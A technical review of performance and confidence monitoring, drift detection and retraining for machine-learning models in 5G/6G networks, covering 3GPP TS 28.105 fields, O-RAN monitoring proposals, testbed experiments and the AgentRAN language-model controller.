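TS 28.105 calls a function that trains or runs models a *producer*, and whoever uses that service a *consumer*. The consumer can be the operator or another network function. The main monitoring signals pass between them as follows:

| Signal | Who computes it | Who receives it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in use | Producer that manages the running model | Operator or other authorised consumer | Deactivation, retraining or replacement |
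| Performance or KPI compared with a threshold | Producer that trains or runs the model | The same producer, using the consumer's thresholds | Retraining |
| Confidence in a decision | Function that runs the model | Controller that uses the decision | The controller may decline to act |
| Quality of input data | Function that supplies the data | For example, the training function | A warning that the model learned from faulty data |

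The producer evaluates a running model by comparing the model's outputs with later measurements from the network, at intervals the operator can set. If the model performs poorly, the operator can return to an earlier version or run the network without AI.

The specification requires every training producer to let consumers set retraining thresholds for performance measurements and KPIs. This requirement does not cover confidence. The specification lists distribution shift as a cause of declining performance, but only the decline triggers retraining. This avoids retraining after benign shifts, but it means retraining starts only after some harm to the network. It also works only where true values or a relevant KPI are available. The specification sets no threshold values because the right measurements depend on the model's task.

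Some provisions guard against bad updates. A consumer can set a minimum performance gain, and a new version that falls short of it should not replace the old one. This resembles the test that rejected most updates in the withheld-pilot study. Operators can also try a model in an emulated network first. For reinforcement learning agents that train on a live network, the consumer can limit how far performance may drop during training, and the producer can choose a fallback if it drops further.

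Each model's record can also describe the conditions it was trained for and those it now runs in. The specification gives the example of a model trained for a city centre, where users move at no more than 30 km/h, that may not suit a rural area. An operator could compare the two descriptions as a form of out-of-distribution detection that takes little computation. This might catch a failure like DeepRx's on an unfamiliar pilot layout, if the description included the layout. But a mismatch may be harmless, since the receiver trained on fast users still worked for slow ones.

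### Confidence as a number from 0 to 100

TS 28.105 has a field for predictive uncertainty, decisionConfidenceScore, which holds a number from 0 to 100 that represents the "dependability/quality of a given decision". Zero means the decision is unusable, but the definition gives no meaning for any other value, so a score of 90 need not mean that such decisions are right 90% of the time. For a throughput forecast, it is also unclear how close the forecast must be to count as right.

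The management system must let a controller request this score, but the data format allows a reply without it. A change request from Ericsson, 3GPP's *Rel 19 CR TS 28.105 Make decisionConfidenceScore attr applicable for Training* (2024), lists the score as optional and the performance score beside it as mandatory.

Another field, modelConfidenceIndication, gives the whole model's expected average confidence on data with the same distribution as the training data, so it cannot be used to detect a distribution shift. The specification describes it as essentially a measure of how far training has converged. Convergence is a poor guide to reliability, as the overconfident single-network demodulator showed.

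Nokia proposed going further in 3GPP's *Input to draftCR Rel-19 TS 28.105 Use case, requirements and solution* (2025). A consumer could set a minimum average confidence that a model must reach before deployment, and the producer would have to report if it could not meet that minimum. As an example of using confidence at run time, Nokia described an operator that takes preventive action only if a model predicts an overload with more than 80% confidence. Each supplier would decide how to calculate confidence, which the proposal described as "implementation specific". The new requirement does not appear in the October 2025 version of TS 28.105.

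Requiring a minimum average confidence would favour overconfident models. Suppose the minimum is 90%. A model that is right 85% of the time and reports an average confidence of 85% fails, although it is calibrated on average. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 95% passes. A better requirement would set a minimum accuracy and a maximum calibration error, both measured on data that the supplier did not choose.

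*Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) updated the specification's machine-readable data model from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0 but did not change the confidence fields.

### Comparing modules from different suppliers

Suppose modules A and B, from different suppliers, each make 100 overload predictions with a score of 90. If 90 of A's predictions and 70 of B's are right, an operator who follows Nokia's 80% rule acts on all 200, and 10 of the actions based on A and 30 of those based on B are unnecessary. A controller that always followed the module with the higher score would favour the more overconfident one.

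The operator can correct this by recording the scores and outcomes for each module. With 100 predictions at a score of 90, the standard error is three percentage points if the score is accurate, so B's 70% would stand out. The operator could then treat B's 90 as 70. TS 28.105 provides much of the data needed, because a consumer can obtain a model's past outputs and the conditions in which it produced them.

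The correction has to be repeated after each retraining, since a new version may compute its scores differently. It can also become wrong when the mix of users changes. The correction requires true answers, and without them an operator cannot check whether two suppliers' scores agree. Confidence would be most useful as a monitoring signal where true answers are missing. A shared definition that outsiders can test, like the one Lin proposed for the radio interface, would at least allow a comparison in a laboratory before deployment.

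Even well-calibrated scores would not show whether decisions are compatible. One module may correctly predict that switching off a cell will save energy while another correctly predicts that sending more users to that cell will raise throughput, but the two actions conflict. Belter and Głąbowski conclude that existing methods offer no unified way to check such combinations at run time. In O-RAN, the usual protection is a set of rules that suppresses some actions or restores earlier settings after performance has fallen.

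### The radio interface and the core

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Native RAN*, describe standards work from the viewpoint of the operator China Mobile. Most of it so far covers how models are handled, including data collection, delivery, activation and fallback to conventional algorithms. The standards do not cover a model's weights or training. Performance monitoring exists only for individual uses, such as beam management or positioning, and Li and colleagues call for a more systematic approach.

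Some division by task is hard to avoid, because the true answer is available in a different place for each one. A common framework could still define what a confidence value means and how quickly a monitor must report it.

The vocabulary also needs work. A draft technical report from 3GPP (2025), TR 22.850, includes an analysis of whether 3GPP groups use terms such as "ML model re-training" consistently. TS 28.105 defines retraining as producing a new version of a model with the same types of input and output, while adapting a general model to a single new task counts as fine-tuning.

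For the 5G core, TS 28.105 covers the management of models in the data analytics function, and TS 23.288 defines the analytics. Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, describe how the core could use this function's predictions. If the function predicts that a slice will become less reliable, the core could limit new connections before the slice misses its service target. They recommend predicting a range or a probability distribution, so that the network can leave a larger safety margin when the prediction is uncertain.

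### What O-RAN's open-source software would collect

O-RAN places model management in the non-real-time controller, but the near-real-time controller holds much of the data needed to check the models. The O-RAN SC, a community that develops open-source software for this architecture, has published an undated proposal to connect model management with monitoring. Monitoring agents in the controllers would send data to a central server, where operators could add their own analysis programs and request retraining.

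The proposed system collects three kinds of data:

- KPIs from the radio network
- the inputs and outputs of each model
- the control messages that result from the model's decisions

KPIs alone are not enough because they can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Changes in the inputs suggest that the environment has changed, and the control messages help show whether the model's own actions lowered the KPIs. The proposal does not include collecting confidence or any other uncertainty estimate, although an operator could probably add one as another output.

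To save capacity, the agents can send summary statistics (mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and skewness) instead of raw data, by default every 5 milliseconds. An xApp makes at most one decision every 10 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond interval would contain at most one decision, too few to calculate a spread. The interval is adjustable, but it would have to be much longer to be useful.

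One suggested analysis program raises an alarm when the skewness of a model's inputs or outputs leaves its normal range. This would miss some large changes, such as a doubling of every traffic measurement, which doubles the mean but leaves the skewness the same. The program also treats a change in the outputs as a sign of a problem with the model. But a good model's outputs should change when the traffic does, so the operator also has to look at the inputs and KPIs.

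### Drift handling on an O-RAN testbed

Gani, Dhruv and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, built a complete loop from monitoring to retraining for a model that forecasts each user's throughput. The testbed used open-source software for the core network, the base station and the near-real-time controller, with one simulated phone. Software replaced the radio link, so the experiment had no real fading or interference. An xApp recorded throughput every second, and the non-real-time controller ran the forecasts and monitored their errors.

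The signal is the root mean square error (RMSE) between predicted and measured throughput. The monitor works as follows:

1. Calculate the RMSE over a sliding window of five measurements.
2. Flag drift if it exceeds a threshold of 4.5 in consecutive windows.
3. If the errors rise steadily from window to window, treat the drift as gradual and switch to another trained model from a catalogue.
4. If they change abruptly, treat the drift as sudden and retrain.

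The switch happens in 500-millisecond steps, while the retraining time depends on the amount of new data. Gani and colleagues chose the monitor's settings with an automatic search designed to limit false alarms. They report 97.9% precision and 100% recall, so the monitor missed no drift and about one alarm in 47 was false. They do not give the number of test cases or say whether the search used the same traffic as the final test.

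The sliding windows could make a sudden drift look gradual. Suppose the forecast error jumps from 1 to 10 and stays there, and the window moves forward one measurement at a time. The first window after the jump contains one large error and four small ones, the next contains two large ones, and so on. The RMSE in these five windows is 4.6, 6.4, 7.8, 9.0 and 10.0. All five values exceed the threshold and they rise steadily, so the rule would switch models instead of retraining.

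In this example, switching may be better than retraining. Just after a sudden change, the network has little data on the new traffic, and a model from the catalogue could take over much sooner than a retrained one. The operator could try the catalogue model first and retrain only if its error is also high. This depends on whether the catalogue contains a model for the new traffic, which the monitor can check by running the candidates on the latest measurements.

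The demonstration did not use predictive uncertainty and had little need for it, since the true throughput arrives within seconds of each forecast.

### A language model that orders retraining

*AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide when to retrain models. The system controls a network through a hierarchy of large language models, which receive KPIs and instructions in ordinary language. Its AI-RAN Factory monitors smaller models and can retrain them.

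They tested it on interference between two operators that share some frequencies. The second operator sends an alert when interference at one of its base stations exceeds a limit. Every 100 milliseconds, an xApp on the first operator's network uses a decision tree to predict whether an alert will arrive in the next second. The tree's inputs are signal strengths measured at the first operator's base stations. If it predicts an alert, the network stops using the shared frequencies for the phone concerned.

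Elkael and colleagues trained the decision tree while the phone moved along a north-south route, then sent the phone west. They used a real base station and phone connected through a channel emulator, and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Situation | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Familiar route | 97% |
| Part of the new route, before retraining | 43% |
| Both routes, after retraining | 95% |

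The language model detected that alerts were increasing despite the xApp's actions to prevent them. It started retraining on recent data from both routes, checked that accuracy had improved and deployed the new version without help from an operator. Measured performance, rather than the decision tree's uncertainty, was again the signal for retraining.

This drift was easy to detect, since an accuracy of 43% on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. A fixed rule such as "retrain below 80%" would also have caught it. The experiment did not compare the language model with such a rule, and the paper does not report how long detection took or how often the language model would retrain unnecessarily. A language model could be more useful when the cause is ambiguous, for example if alerts rise because the other operator has lowered its limit.

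The xApp's own actions also hide some of its mistakes. When it predicts an alert, the network frees the shared frequencies and no alert arrives, whether or not one would have come otherwise. Alerts therefore reveal when the xApp failed to predict one, but not when it gave up capacity unnecessarily. An xApp that always predicted an alert would appear to work perfectly. To measure false predictions, the operator would have to ignore some predictions of an alert and risk causing interference. Calibrated uncertainty could help the operator limit these checks to cases where the predicted probability of an alert is close to 50%.

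A separate experiment with AgentRAN used real radio transmission with three commercial modems in a laboratory. A language model gradually allowed home broadband users more throughput until emergency cameras fell below their guaranteed rate. The model detected the shortfall from the KPIs and quickly reversed the change. This kind of correction requires no retraining, but it happens only after the cameras have lost some capacity.

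### Evidence from live networks

Li and colleagues report a field trial of AI functions with more than 5,000 of China Mobile's 5G-Advanced base stations. The trial reduced energy use and delay over the radio link, and improved identification of the causes of faults. These results show that AI modules can run at scale in a working network, but not whether uncertainty played any part in monitoring them, because an operator could achieve the same gains by watching KPIs alone.

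The evidence for uncertainty signals comes from simulations and recorded data. The Ericsson and Huawei studies used data from real networks, but neither shows an operator retraining a live model because its uncertainty had risen. The Verizon study comes closer to operational conditions, but its best-supported trigger for retraining was measured error rather than uncertainty.

Mehrnia and colleagues list moving from offline studies to live networks as an open problem for KPI prediction in general. An operator could take this step at low risk with an uncertainty monitor by running it beside the existing KPI alarms without letting it control anything. After several months, the records would show how often uncertainty rose before a KPI fell, how often it rose for no apparent reason, and which failures the monitor missed.
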